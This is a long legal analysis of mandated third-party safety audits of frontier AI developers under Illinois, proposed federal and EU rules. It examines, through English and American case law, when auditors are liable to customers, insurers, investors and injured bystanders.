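| Developers covered | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
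| Who does the work | An independent auditor | An independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a federal licence to assess developers |
| Frequency | Yearly | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Question | Has the developer substantially complied with its own safety framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations adequate? |
| First to receive the report | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, at the same time |
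| Public version | A summary and a redacted copy within 30 days | A summary and a redacted copy within 30 days |

The largest developers would need both. The compliance audit closely resembles the Illinois one, and its report would contain nearly the same information, but its scope is slightly narrower. The auditor would check the developer's conduct only against its published framework, so the accuracy of the developer's public statements about risk would matter only if the framework covered it.

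The bill is inconsistent about who sees the full compliance report. One provision gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to a redacted version. Another requires any developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Together, they seem to give the Under Secretary the full report, which is more than the Illinois Act expressly gives any state official. The bill is clearer about IVO assessments, since both officials could see the unredacted report and its supporting materials on request.

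An IVO would have to answer the much harder question of whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for an AI model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model brings $5 billion of benefits a year and that the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the yearly chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million a year, and the benefits easily outweigh it. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, which is twice the benefits.

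Two competent IVOs could agree on every test result and still disagree about which of those probabilities is closer to the truth. They could not settle the disagreement later by checking a record, and even a catastrophe would not prove that the lower estimate was careless. The auditor of a financial model avoids such questions by leaving the traffic forecast to others, but under the bill, making the equivalent forecast would be the IVO's main job. Each IVO would also propose its own benchmarks when applying for its licence, so two favourable reports might not mean the same thing.

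The IVO's report would describe the scope, period, materials and methods of the assessment, any limits on the IVO's access, any weaknesses it found and the corrective actions it recommends. A senior official of the IVO would certify that the report is accurate and omits no material information. This is a strong claim, since the IVO can only examine what the developer shows it.

A signed opinion would come later. Suppose the developer receives the report on 1 March:

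1. By 15 March, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
2. Within seven days of getting that answer, so by 22 March at the latest, the IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
3. By 31 March, the developer sends the Under Secretary a follow-up report that includes the opinion. By the same date it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's original report.

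The publication rule covers the original report but does not mention the follow-up. A hospital could therefore read that the IVO had found a serious weakness and never learn whether the IVO thought the developer's fix was good enough. The bill also exempts assessment reports and supporting materials from federal freedom-of-information requests, so the hospital probably could not use one to get the IVO's opinion of the fix.

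Redactions could also remove much of what the hospital wants to know from the original report. The grounds for redaction include protecting a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", which may be the safeguards the IVO assessed. This ground is reasonable because a detailed account of a safeguard can help someone get around it. The Under Secretary would review a redaction that federal or participating state officials thought too broad, but the bill gives customers and insurers no way to request a review.

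The bill's audit and assessment provisions also do not specify who may rely on either report. But the bill would make a licensed IVO immune from almost all claims over catastrophic harm, so a right to rely would do little to help anyone recover the losses these assessments mainly concern.

If the bill passed, a developer subject to the Illinois audit might need only the federal one. The Illinois General Assembly allowed developers to comply by following a federal law that state officials have designated as substantially equivalent, if that law requires third-party audits at least as strict as the state's and meets conditions on incident reporting. The federal rules on redaction and access could therefore matter even to readers in Illinois.

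### Connecticut, Virginia and the European Union

Connecticut plans a pilot of IVOs from July 2027. Virginia's SB 384 only directs state officials to evaluate whether an IVO system would be feasible and what effect it would have, according to DLA Piper. A pilot would be a good chance to test different reliance terms with a few willing customers and insurers, before a legislature requires one public report to serve thousands of readers.

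The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it commit to having qualified, independent outside evaluators test their most advanced models for systemic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if an early search doesn't find a qualified evaluator.

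The developer reports on each AI model to the European Commission's AI Office and includes the evaluators' reports where they are available and confidentiality allows. The public gets a summary of the developer's report, with sensitive parts removed, only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The evaluators supply test results but do not have to conclude whether the developer followed its framework or whether its safeguards are adequate, so the AI Office has to make those judgments. The Code sets no terms on which a customer or an insurer could rely on the evaluators' work.

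### Who would read the reports, and what they could lose

The developer's directors can see everything the auditor reports. Officials' access depends on the law. Under the Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act, a hospital, an insurer, a lender, an investor and a member of the public would all read the same redacted copy, and under the accord they might read nothing. Unlike the toll road's banks, these readers make different decisions throughout the year. A hospital choosing an AI model in March may find that the newest audit covers a period before the model's release.

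Some customers may do better with a private report. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and the AI certification body AIUC. It combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. A business buying those agents would get more recent evidence about them than a yearly audit of the developer's framework could provide.

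The readers' losses differ in kind as well as in size. Suppose an insurer has written 200 policies of $5 million each for businesses that use the same AI model. If one undetected flaw leads to a full claim on every policy, the insurer pays $1 billion, whereas an error in the toll road's spreadsheet affects only one project. A lender to an AI developer, like the toll road's banks, can lose little more than it lent, but its loan could fail because of an event that no audit of past compliance would predict. For example, under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend an AI model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer would lose the income from it.

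Investors could lose a great deal from an incident that these audits are not designed to prevent. Both the Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act exclude falls in share value from property damage. An incident that reduced the value of a developer's shares by $20 billion but injured nobody and damaged little property would not be catastrophic under either definition.

Unlike all the others, most members of the public make no decision based on the report. A bystander (someone harmed by an AI system who neither read the opinion nor dealt with the developer) may suffer the worst loss without having relied on anything.

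| Reader | Decision | Possible loss if the opinion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's board | Whether to release an AI model, delay it or pay for stronger safeguards | Penalties, lawsuits and lost sales for the company; possible claims against directors |
| Regulator | Whether to investigate, sue or restrict an AI model | Little money of its own; harm to the public that it could have prevented |
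| Business customer | Whether to buy the AI model, and for which tasks | The price paid, the cost of replacing the system, and claims from its own customers or patients |
| Insurer | Whether to offer cover, at what price and with which exclusions | Claims on underpriced policies, possibly many at once |
| Lender | Whether to lend to the developer, and on what terms | Unpaid principal and interest |
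| Investor | Whether to buy, hold or sell shares, and at what price | A fall in the value of the shares, up to the whole investment |
| Public | Often none; some people choose whether to use a product | Death, injury, damage to property or financial loss |

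## Who can sue an auditor without a reliance letter

Without a contract or a reliance letter, a hospital that loses money because of a careless safety audit must persuade a court that the auditor owed it a duty of care. People physically injured by an AI system have a different legal route. British and American judges developed the rules on duty of care for such losses in disputes over bank references, company accounts and similar documents. None of those disputes involved AI, so applying the rules to a safety opinion requires inference, though some inferences are much more reliable than others.

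### What the auditor knew about the reader

The modern English law began with a case about a bank reference. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, was placing orders for a client, Easipower, and would have to pay for them if Easipower did not. The agency's bank asked Easipower's bank, Heller, about Easipower's finances. As Doyles Arbitration Lawyers' *Hedley Byrne & Co v Heller & Partners* recounts, Heller gave a favourable reference marked "without responsibility", and the agency relied on it and lost a substantial sum.

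In 1963 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted that a careless statement could make its author liable for purely financial loss even without a contract. Designing Buildings' *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd* reproduces the principle from the law report. The principle covers someone who gives information or advice in the course of business, who should realise that the person asking trusts their skill or judgment, and who does not clearly disclaim responsibility. Hedley Byrne lost because Heller had disclaimed responsibility.

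An audit report also reaches people who asked the auditor nothing, whereas Hedley Byrne had asked a question through its bank. The leading case about such people is the House of Lords' *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Shares in Fidelity, a maker of electrical equipment, fell from 143p in March 1984 to 63p by early June, after poor results. Caparo began buying, held 29.9% by early July, and then took over the company at 125p a share. It alleged that Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of about £1.3 million when the company had really lost more than £400,000. Caparo argued that the auditor, Touche Ross, should have foreseen that a company in this position might attract a bidder who would rely on the accounts.

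The House of Lords assumed that Caparo's allegations were true and still found no duty. It limited liability to cases where the author knew who would receive a statement and for what specific purpose, and the recipient relied on it. Parliament required the annual audit to help shareholders exercise their rights as a group at the company's general meeting, for example by replacing the directors, and not to help anyone choose investments. Caparo already owned some Fidelity shares by the time of the meeting, but this did not give it a claim, because buying more was outside the audit's purpose. A reader who is entitled to receive a report may therefore still have no claim for losses from using it for another purpose.

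In new situations, English judges now decide whether a duty of care exists by analogy with decided cases. They say the three-part test that lawyers often draw from *Caparo* was never meant as a universal formula. Under that test, the loss must be foreseeable, the relationship must be close enough, and a duty must be fair, just and reasonable. For an AI safety opinion, the nearest analogies are probably a company audit or a surveyor's report.

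A Scottish court let a bank's claim against auditors go ahead in *Royal Bank of Scotland plc v Bannerman Johnstone Maclay* (2002). The bank had lent to a company and claimed to have relied on its audited accounts. The auditors argued that they had not prepared the accounts for the bank. The judge held that they did not need to have done so, because they knew the bank would use the accounts in its lending decisions and could have disclaimed responsibility. They knew about this use partly because an auditor has to consider whether the company can stay in business, which can involve reading its loan terms. The appeal judges also let the claim go ahead, in an opinion that ICAEW dates to 23 May 2005.

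The auditor of an AI developer could acquire similar knowledge without seeking it. For example, it might find an insurance application in the developer's files that promises the insurer a copy of the next safety audit. If the auditor then stays silent, the insurer has a much better argument than someone who downloads the report.

### Notices that shut readers out

After the 2002 ruling, British auditors began adding to their reports a paragraph that became known as a Bannerman disclaimer. Travers Smith's *Auditors' disclaimer dodged, for now* quotes a version in which the auditors "will not accept or assume responsibility to anyone other than the company" and its members as a body.

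The notice defeated a large claim in *Barclays Bank v Grant Thornton* (2015). According to Brick Court Chambers (2015), Barclays had given the Von Essen hotel group a £250 million loan facility and alleged that it kept lending in reliance on two audit reports. Two employees had overstated the group's finances, and the auditor had not uncovered the fraud. Company law did not require these audits. According to Stephens Scown's *Effect of disclaimer of responsibility to third parties*, Barclays alleged that the very purpose of the reports was to inform the group's lenders. The judge still ended the case without a trial because of the notice. CMS's *Effect of disclaimer clause in audit report* adds that he clearly thought the auditor could have owed Barclays a duty without it.

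EAGK, an accountancy firm, relied on a similar notice when the buyer of a company sued it over the company's accounts, but failed to end the claim early. Mondaq's *How effective are Bannerman disclaimers* reports that the court refused to strike out the claim because the buyer had a realistic prospect of success. One of the court's reasons, according to Travers Smith, was that Barclays was a sophisticated financial business that knew all about these disclaimers. The ruling did not decide whether EAGK was liable.

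English law is more protective of ordinary people. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender, and the buyer paid for the valuation. The surveyor knew she would probably rely on it. The House of Lords held that the surveyor's disclaimer was unreasonable and therefore ineffective, partly because buyers of such houses could not easily pay for a second survey. A small clinic choosing an AI model could make a similar argument, since it cannot pay for its own inspection of the developer. But the clinic is a business, and unlike the house buyer, it has not paid for the report.

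### Losses outside the opinion's purpose

A reader to whom the auditor owes a duty may still recover only part of its loss. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), the auditor had wrongly advised a small mutual lender that it could use hedge accounting, which would have kept swings in the value of its interest rate swaps (contracts that protect against changes in interest rates) from disrupting its accounts. The society bought long-term swaps on that basis. When the mistake came to light, it had to report large losses on the swaps, no longer had enough capital to satisfy its regulator, and paid heavily to end the contracts early.

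Grant Thornton admitted negligence but argued that falling interest rates had caused the loss. The UK Supreme Court (2021) used the case to restate how judges decide which losses a professional's duty covers. Linklaters' *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* explains that the court looks objectively at the purpose of the advice. The society had wanted to know whether it could hold the swaps without harming its capital position, and it suffered the harm that correct advice would have prevented. The auditor was therefore liable for the cost of ending the swaps, but the court halved the damages because the society had also been negligent (Conventus Law, 2021).

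The same judges decided a medical case, *Khan v Meadows*, on the same day. A woman had asked her doctor whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, and the doctor wrongly led her to believe she did not. Her son was born with haemophilia and unrelated autism. She would have ended the pregnancy if she had known about the haemophilia, but the doctor had to pay only the costs of the haemophilia, because the consultation was only about that condition.

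In the toll road example, the audit excluded the traffic forecast, so an English court would probably limit the banks' damages to the £19.1 million loss from the spreadsheet error, even without a liability cap.

For the same reason, an opinion on safeguards against biological weapons would not support a claim by a customer whose patient records leaked. The case is harder if those safeguards fail, a regulator suspends the AI model, and a hospital loses access to it. The auditor examined the safeguards that failed, but would argue that the opinion was about preventing weapons, not keeping hospitals' software running. The result could depend on how the report states the opinion's purpose.

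### The American tests

American law on auditors starts with *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* (1931), the New York case in which Judge Cardozo warned of unlimited liability. The accountants had certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, and supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that the company would show them to lenders and others. The balance sheet showed a net worth of more than $1 million, but the company was insolvent. Ultramares relied on one of the copies when it lent to the company, and it lost its money. The accountants had not known that Ultramares would receive a copy.

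Cardozo rejected the negligence claim but allowed a new trial for fraud. In his view, accountants who certify that they know something is true, when they do not know it, may be liable for fraud even to strangers. Serious carelessness can be evidence that they did not honestly believe their own certificate.

New York's highest court turned this into a more definite test in *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985). The auditor must have known that the client would use the report for a particular purpose and that a known party intended to rely on it for that purpose. The auditor must also have done something that linked it to that party and showed that it understood the party's reliance. The lenders in *Credit Alliance* failed because they could not point to any direct dealings with the auditor. In a companion case, the court let a bank's claim proceed because the auditors had communicated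 with the bank repeatedly about the borrower's finances.

Many other states follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American tort law. Under section 552, someone who carelessly supplies false information in business is liable to a limited group of people whom the supplier intends to guide or knows the client intends to guide. The loss must also come from the kind of transaction the information was meant to influence.

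An auditor can be liable to a third party whose name it did not know. In one of the Restatement's examples, a company tells its auditor that it needs an audit to get a $50,000 bank loan and has a particular bank in mind. If the company borrows from a different bank, that bank can sue the auditor, unless the company had said that the audit was only for the first bank.

California adopted section 552 for auditors in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co.*, in an opinion by Lucas (1992). Investors had invested in Osborne Computer after seeing its audited accounts for 1982, and the company went bankrupt within months. The investors' expert found more than 40 faults in the audit and concluded that a reported operating profit of $69,000 should have been a loss of more than $3 million. According to Lucas, the expert also found that the auditors had discovered weaknesses in the company's controls but had not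 reported them to management.

The jury found the auditor negligent and awarded the investors about $4.3 million. The California Supreme Court reversed the award, holding that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client. Other readers can sue for negligent misrepresentation (a careless false statement on which the reader relies) only if they meet the conditions in section 552. The investors recovered nothing because the jury had already rejected that claim.

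One reason for this decision was that the client prepares the accounts and controls most of the information, so full liability to every reader could be far out of proportion to the auditor's fault. This argument also applies to AI developers, who control access to their models and records. Another reason was that investors who want more protection can do their own checks or negotiate for it. This reason is less convincing for AI, because a hospital cannot inspect a frontier developer's internal operations and may have no bargaining power with the auditor. The court also doubted that wider liability would improve audits, and thought it might make them more expensive and harder to get.

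New Jersey's highest court widened liability in 1983 by allowing claims from readers whose reliance the accountant could have foreseen. The state legislature replaced that rule in 1995, as NJCPA's *The Privity Law* describes. A bank there can now sue only if the accountant acknowledged in writing that the bank intended to rely on the work, which is close to requiring a reliance letter.

### Illinois, and auditors who are not accountants

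Illinois matters most for AI audits because it is the only one of these states that requires them. Under its special rule for accountants, the Illinois General Assembly's *225 ILCS 450/30.1*, an accountant can be liable to someone outside the contract only for fraud or intentional misrepresentation, or if it knew that "a primary intent of the client" was for the work to benefit or influence the particular person suing.

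The accountant can narrow its liability further by giving the client a written list of the people meant to rely on the work and sending those people a copy. It is then liable only to them and the client. In *Atlas v. Mayer Hoffman McCann* (2019), companies sued an accounting firm for failing to discover an employee's embezzlement. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Atlas v. Mayer Hoffman McCann, P.C* reports that the audit contract itself met the requirement for a written list, so the claim failed.

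Illinois appellate judges have held that an outsider can still succeed where no list exists, by using other evidence of what the client intended and the accountant knew. They revived one lawsuit against an auditor that had allegedly addressed its opinions to each investor in a group of funds and sent the opinions to them directly.

The statute has had critics since it took effect in 1986. *Accountants' Privity Shield*, by the law professor Polelle, called its standard "peculiar", questioned whether it was consistent with the state's constitution, and concluded that it should not be the law in Illinois. The statute is due to expire on 1 January 2029, a year after the duty to have AI audits begins, unless the legislature renews it.

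This protection covers people and firms "licensed or authorized to practice" under the Illinois General Assembly's *Illinois Public Accounting Act*, and their employees. It applies to their "professional services" and is not expressly limited to work on financial statements. It would therefore probably protect an accounting firm that audits an AI developer's safety practices, and a biologist on the firm's staff. It would probably also protect out-of-state accountants who have the right to practise in Illinois.

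A specialist AI testing company would probably not be protected. It can do many kinds of assessment without an accountant's licence, as long as it does not present itself as a certified public accountant. It might argue that this makes it "authorized" under the accounting law, but being free to do work that needs no licence is different from having authority to practise as an accountant.

The testing company would face the ordinary Illinois law of negligent misrepresentation, which can allow people other than the client to sue. In *Rozny v. Marnul* (1969), the state's highest court held a surveyor liable to a home buyer who relied on a survey prepared for someone else. The surveyor had printed a guarantee of accuracy on the survey, which would be unwise for an AI auditor to do. Two firms that made the same mistakes in the same AI audit could therefore face different claims because only one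 has an accounting licence.

The table shows how these tests apply to an insurer that loses money because of a careless safety audit. In each case, the report has no non-reliance notice, and if the auditor is a licensed accountant, there is no written list unless stated. The answers are inferences from the cases and statutes above.

| What happened | New York | California | Illinois: licensed accountant | Illinois: other auditor |
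|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer downloaded the published report | Almost certainly no claim | Almost certainly no claim | Almost certainly no claim | Probably no claim |
| The developer told the auditor that it would use the report to get insurance, but named no insurer | Probably no claim | Probably a claim | Probably no claim | Probably a claim |
| The auditor met the insurer to discuss its findings before the insurer set its price | Probably a claim | Probably a claim | Probably a claim, unless a written list omits the insurer | Probably a claim |

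An AI audit could easily involve several of these states. If the developer is in California, the insurer is in New York and Illinois requires the audit, the parties might spend a lot of time and money arguing over which state's law applies. A reliance letter would normally specify this.

### Investors and section 11

People who buy shares in a public offering have a much stronger claim than ordinary readers. Before a company offers shares to the American public, it generally has to file a registration statement describing its business and risks. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if that document contained a materially false or misleading statement when it became effective. They usually do not have to prove that they read the statement or relied on it. People who later buy the shares on the stock market can also sue if they can trace them to that registration statement.

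The company is liable even if it was careful. An expert, such as an accountant or engineer, can also be liable for a report or other part of the document that it prepared or certified, but only if it agreed in writing to be named. The expert has a defence if it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe its statements were true. No court seems to have decided whether an AI safety auditor is this kind of expert, but the law covers any person "whose profession gives authority to" a statement, so a professional testing firm probably qualifies.

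A wrong opinion is not automatically a false statement. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can still be misleading if it leaves out facts about how the speaker reached it. Suppose an auditor gives the opinion that a safeguard is effective but omits that the developer refused to let the auditor test the version customers use. Investors could argue that the opinion implied a better basis than it had.

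Anthropic recently went through this process. It filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026. On 18 November, US regulators declared the statement effective and Anthropic set the price at $83 a share. The offering closed two days later with 1.127 billion shares sold, according to Anthropic (2026), for about $93.5 billion.

Anthropic's S-1 contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. They include a warning, quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing still downplays the danger considerably. Warnings like these make it harder for investors to claim they weren't told about a risk. They would be less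 useful against a claim that a specific statement, such as an auditor's conclusion that a particular safeguard works, was false.

The audits under the White House accord are probably too late for Anthropic's registration statement, but they could appear in a later Anthropic offering or in another developer's. A developer that quotes or summarises an auditor's opinion as the work of an expert generally has to file the auditor's written consent.

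The auditor has strong reasons to refuse to be named. Suppose a developer sells 1.127 billion shares at $83, names the auditor with its consent, and the price falls to $60 when the safeguard fails. Investors lose $23 a share, or about $25.9 billion. The auditor could reduce its liability by proving that part of the fall had other causes, but a non-reliance notice or liability cap would not protect it from investors, because the Securities Act voids any term that requires buyers to give up their rights under the Act.

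Credit rating agencies faced a similar choice in 2010, when Congress removed a rule that had protected them from section 11. They refused to let companies name them in registration statements. Because the rules required companies to disclose the ratings, some bond sales stalled until the regulator's staff let companies leave the ratings out. AI safety auditors would probably refuse to be named too. The developer could still make its own safety claims, and investors could sue it if those claims were misleading, but the auditor would not be liable as a named expert.

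An investor who buys shares after reading a safety report on a developer's website has no section 11 claim against the auditor if the registration statement does not include the report. If the audit was merely careless, the investor would be in much the same position as Caparo.

### When a statute requires the report

The Illinois Act on AI safety makes developers publish their audit reports, so customers, insurers and investors are all foreseeable readers. It is settled law in England, New York and California that foreseeability alone does not make an auditor liable to a reader. It seems fairly safe to infer that courts there would not treat everyone who can read a report online as known recipients or a limited group.

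The purpose of the statute requiring an audit could narrow or widen the auditor's duty. In *Caparo* it narrowed the duty, since Parliament had required the audit for the shareholders as a group and not for investors. A court could read the Illinois Act the same way, because the audit checks legal compliance, state officials receive a copy of the report, and only the attorney general can seek penalties. On that reading, the audit exists to help the state supervise developers, and a hospital that uses it to choose software does so at its own risk.

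The hospital could reasonably reply that officials receive their own copy, so the legislature must have had some other reason to require publication on a website. But the auditor probably has the stronger argument, because the Act does not identify any purchase, loan or insurance policy that the report is meant to guide.

A separate rule in Section 552 could widen the auditor's duty. A person under a public duty to give information is liable to anyone in the class the duty is meant to benefit, for losses in the transactions in which it is meant to protect them. Under the Illinois Act, the developer has the duty to publish, so the auditor could argue that this rule does not apply to auditors. The rule fits the federal FRONTIER Act better, because an independent verification organization would itself have to report to the government, although the bill's immunity would still apply.

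A regulator may have a better claim than the public. In *Arthur Andersen v. Superior Court* (1998), California's Insurance Commissioner sued the auditor of a failed insurer that had been required by law to file audited accounts with the state. The auditor argued that under *Bily* it owed no duty to the interests the Commissioner represented. The trial court refused to dismiss the claim, and the appeal court left that ruling in place. The auditor had known exactly which official would use its report and why.

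The attorney general of Illinois could also be an intended reader of an AI audit. But the Commissioner had taken charge of the failed insurer and could seek money for it and its creditors. The Illinois Act gives no official a similar role for an AI developer's customers, so the attorney general probably has no financial loss to claim.

A report that the law requires a developer to publish can probably include a non-reliance notice. The Illinois Act requires publication, but it does not require anyone to accept liability to the report's readers. It also has no express ban on waivers like the one in the Securities Act. A clear notice would also make it difficult for readers to show that the auditor intended to guide them or that their reliance was justified. If courts follow *Barclays*, the notice would probably defeat a large insurer's claim.

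The notice is less certain to defeat a small customer's claim, especially if a court decides that the legislature required publication for that customer's benefit. A notice that cancelled that protection could be unenforceable. Also, if the notice appears only in the redacted report, someone who read only the published summary can say that they never saw it. The auditor should therefore require the developer to include the notice in both documents.

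No notice would protect an auditor that lies about its work. If the auditor certifies that it ran 1,000 tests when it ran only 100, even a reader it has never heard of may be able to sue for fraud. *Ultramares* left that claim open in New York, and the Illinois protection for accountants expressly excludes fraud.

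## Auditors' liability to injured people who never read the opinion

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to help make a toxin and releases it at a railway station, where a commuter breathes it in and falls seriously ill. The developer had claimed its safeguards prevented this kind of misuse, and a careless auditor had endorsed that claim in a signed opinion.

The commuter can't claim against the auditor the way the lenders can. A bank gets its right to claim by signing a reliance letter, but nobody could have sent her one, because nobody knew she would be a victim. She can't argue that she relied on the opinion, because she never read it. And the liability cap that five banks negotiated was based on the size of a loan, not on the cost of her medical care.

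In some ways, an injured person's position is stronger than a bank's. She has suffered a physical injury, and courts are warier of claims for pure economic loss. She also never agreed to a liability cap or a non-reliance notice. In England, no contract term or notice can exclude a business's liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

The commuter's main problem is that others created the danger that poisoned her, and the auditor only failed to notice it. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, requires everyone to take reasonable care to avoid injuring people or damaging property. That duty already applies to developers. But the law does not usually make people pay for failing to protect strangers, so the commuter has to show that the auditor took on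 some responsibility for her safety.

### Careless inspections in American law

Many American courts decide such claims under section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the same summary of American law whose section 552 covers readers' financial losses. The version in Kansas Courts' *Roe v Kansas Dept Of SRS* applies when someone agrees to do work for another, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that a third person's safety depends on it. If the work is careless and the third person suffers physical harm, the inspector is liable when at least one of these conditions holds:

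- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The inspector had taken over a duty that the client owed to the third person.
- The harm happened because the client or the third person relied on the inspector's work.

The client's reliance can therefore be enough, even if the injured person has never heard of the auditor. Lower courts in Georgia had disagreed on this point before the state's Supreme Court adopted section 324A in *Huggins v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Company* (1980), a lawsuit against an insurer. Not every court has followed section 324A's wording. A dissenting judge in *Daugherty v. Fuller Engineering Service Corp* complained that the majority had required reliance by the injured person, at least where the defendant had failed to act.

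Insurers that inspected workplaces were among the early defendants. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964), the Illinois Supreme Court held an insurer liable for injuries that followed careless safety inspections, even though the insurer had not charged for the inspections.

Product certifiers can face similar claims. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a fire extinguisher exploded and injured the plaintiff. Underwriters' Laboratories, a safety testing organisation, had approved the design, and a federal judge in Delaware refused to dismiss the claim against it before trial. The judge reasoned that a careless approval would have increased the risk compared with a careful one. On that reasoning, almost any inspection that carelessly misses a dangerous flaw meets the first condition. Other judges have compared the risk with the risk without any inspection, which makes the condition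 much harder to meet.

In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* for negligent misrepresentation after she slipped in new shoes that had the magazine's seal of approval. The case is of limited help to the commuter because the woman said she had relied on the seal when she bought the shoes, so she was not a bystander.

A tester that never agreed to protect anyone may have no legal duty to strangers. Kansas courts require evidence that the defendant took on an obligation or intended its services to benefit someone else. In *Reeser v. NGK North American, Inc.* (Pennsylvania Superior Court, 2011), an engineering firm had tested a beryllium plant's emissions in 1971 and 1982 and found them above federal limits. It told the plant's owners but not the government or the neighbours, who later sued. The trial judge ruled for the firm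 without a trial, and the appeal concerned whether testing for the owners amounted to an undertaking to protect the neighbours. An AI tester whose contract lets it report a dangerous flaw only to the developer would be in a similar position.

There is also little law on safety consultants. When the California Court of Appeal considered whether a consultant owed a duty to its client's workers, it noted that the state Supreme Court had never applied section 324A to a safety consultant.

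### An aircraft inspector and a ship surveyor in England

English judges reached opposite results in two cases about inspectors. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), a passenger was injured when a home-built light aircraft crashed on a test flight. An inspector had certified the aircraft as fit to fly, although its gearbox did not suit its propeller. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed the passenger a duty of care. The passenger did not need to have seen the certificate, because the whole purpose of the inspection was to protect people in and under the aircraft.

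In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock* (1995), a cargo ship developed a crack in its hull. A surveyor from a classification society, which sets and checks standards for ships, first called for permanent repairs but then let the ship sail with temporary ones. The ship sank about a week later. The cargo owners lost goods worth about $6 million but could recover only about $500,000 from the shipowner, because the law limited the shipowner's liability. They sued the society for the rest, and the House of Lords held that it owed them no duty of care.

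The society owed the cargo owners no duty even though their damage was physical, so physical damage does not guarantee a duty. But international rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, and both sides bought insurance on that basis. A claim against the society would have upset this division and added another layer of insurance and litigation. The commuter has made no such bargain with anyone, so *Perrett* is the better analogy, though an imperfect one because the aircraft inspector could endanger only a few people at a time.

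### The breast implant litigation

The litigation over implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, is the fullest test so far of a certifier's liability to people it never dealt with. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen report in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that PIP's managers saved money by filling some implants, chosen at random, with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical silicone. A woman could find out which kind she had only by having the implants removed.

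TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, was PIP's notified body, an organization that an EU country has designated to check products against EU law. PIP needed its approval to put the CE mark on the implants and sell them in the EU. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed that approval three times, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. In March 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also certified the design of PIP's implants, which specified a medical gel made by the company Nusil. It did not certify that any particular implant contained that gel.

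TÜV visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, each time with advance notice. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV never inspected business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. French health inspectors discovered the other gel in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation the same month, and women with its implants looked for someone else to sue.

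Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. German judges asked the EU court what a notified body is supposed to do and for whose benefit. The court gave three answers in 2017:

- A notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records. But it must stay alert, and if there is evidence that a product may break the rules, it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.
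- The purpose of its work is to protect the people who use the product.
- National law decides whether those people can claim damages from it. The EU rule that notified bodies must carry liability insurance does not by itself give patients a claim.

The second answer removed an important defence. A German appeal court had ruled that TÜV owed patients nothing because certification existed only to get products onto the market. But the outcomes in Germany and France still differed.

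| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon, first French case | Held TÜV liable and awarded about €3,000 each in interim damages |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence, first French case | Reversed the Toulon ruling |
| January 2017 | Toulon, second French case | Held TÜV liable to more than 20,000 women |
| June 2017 | Germany's highest civil court | Dismissed Schmitt's claim |
| October 2018 | France's highest civil court, first case | Quashed the 2015 ruling and ordered a new appeal |
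| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence, second case | Held TÜV liable |
| May 2021 | Paris, first case | Held TÜV liable, but only for September 2006 to April 2010 |
| May 2023 | France's highest civil court, second case | Upheld the finding of carelessness but reopened the question of compensation |

The difference came largely from the evidence. The German judges looked at what Schmitt had submitted and found nothing that should have alerted TÜV before she received her implants. The French judges had the results of a criminal investigation, which established that PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. TÜV's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department, and PIP had not falsified its records of Nusil purchases.

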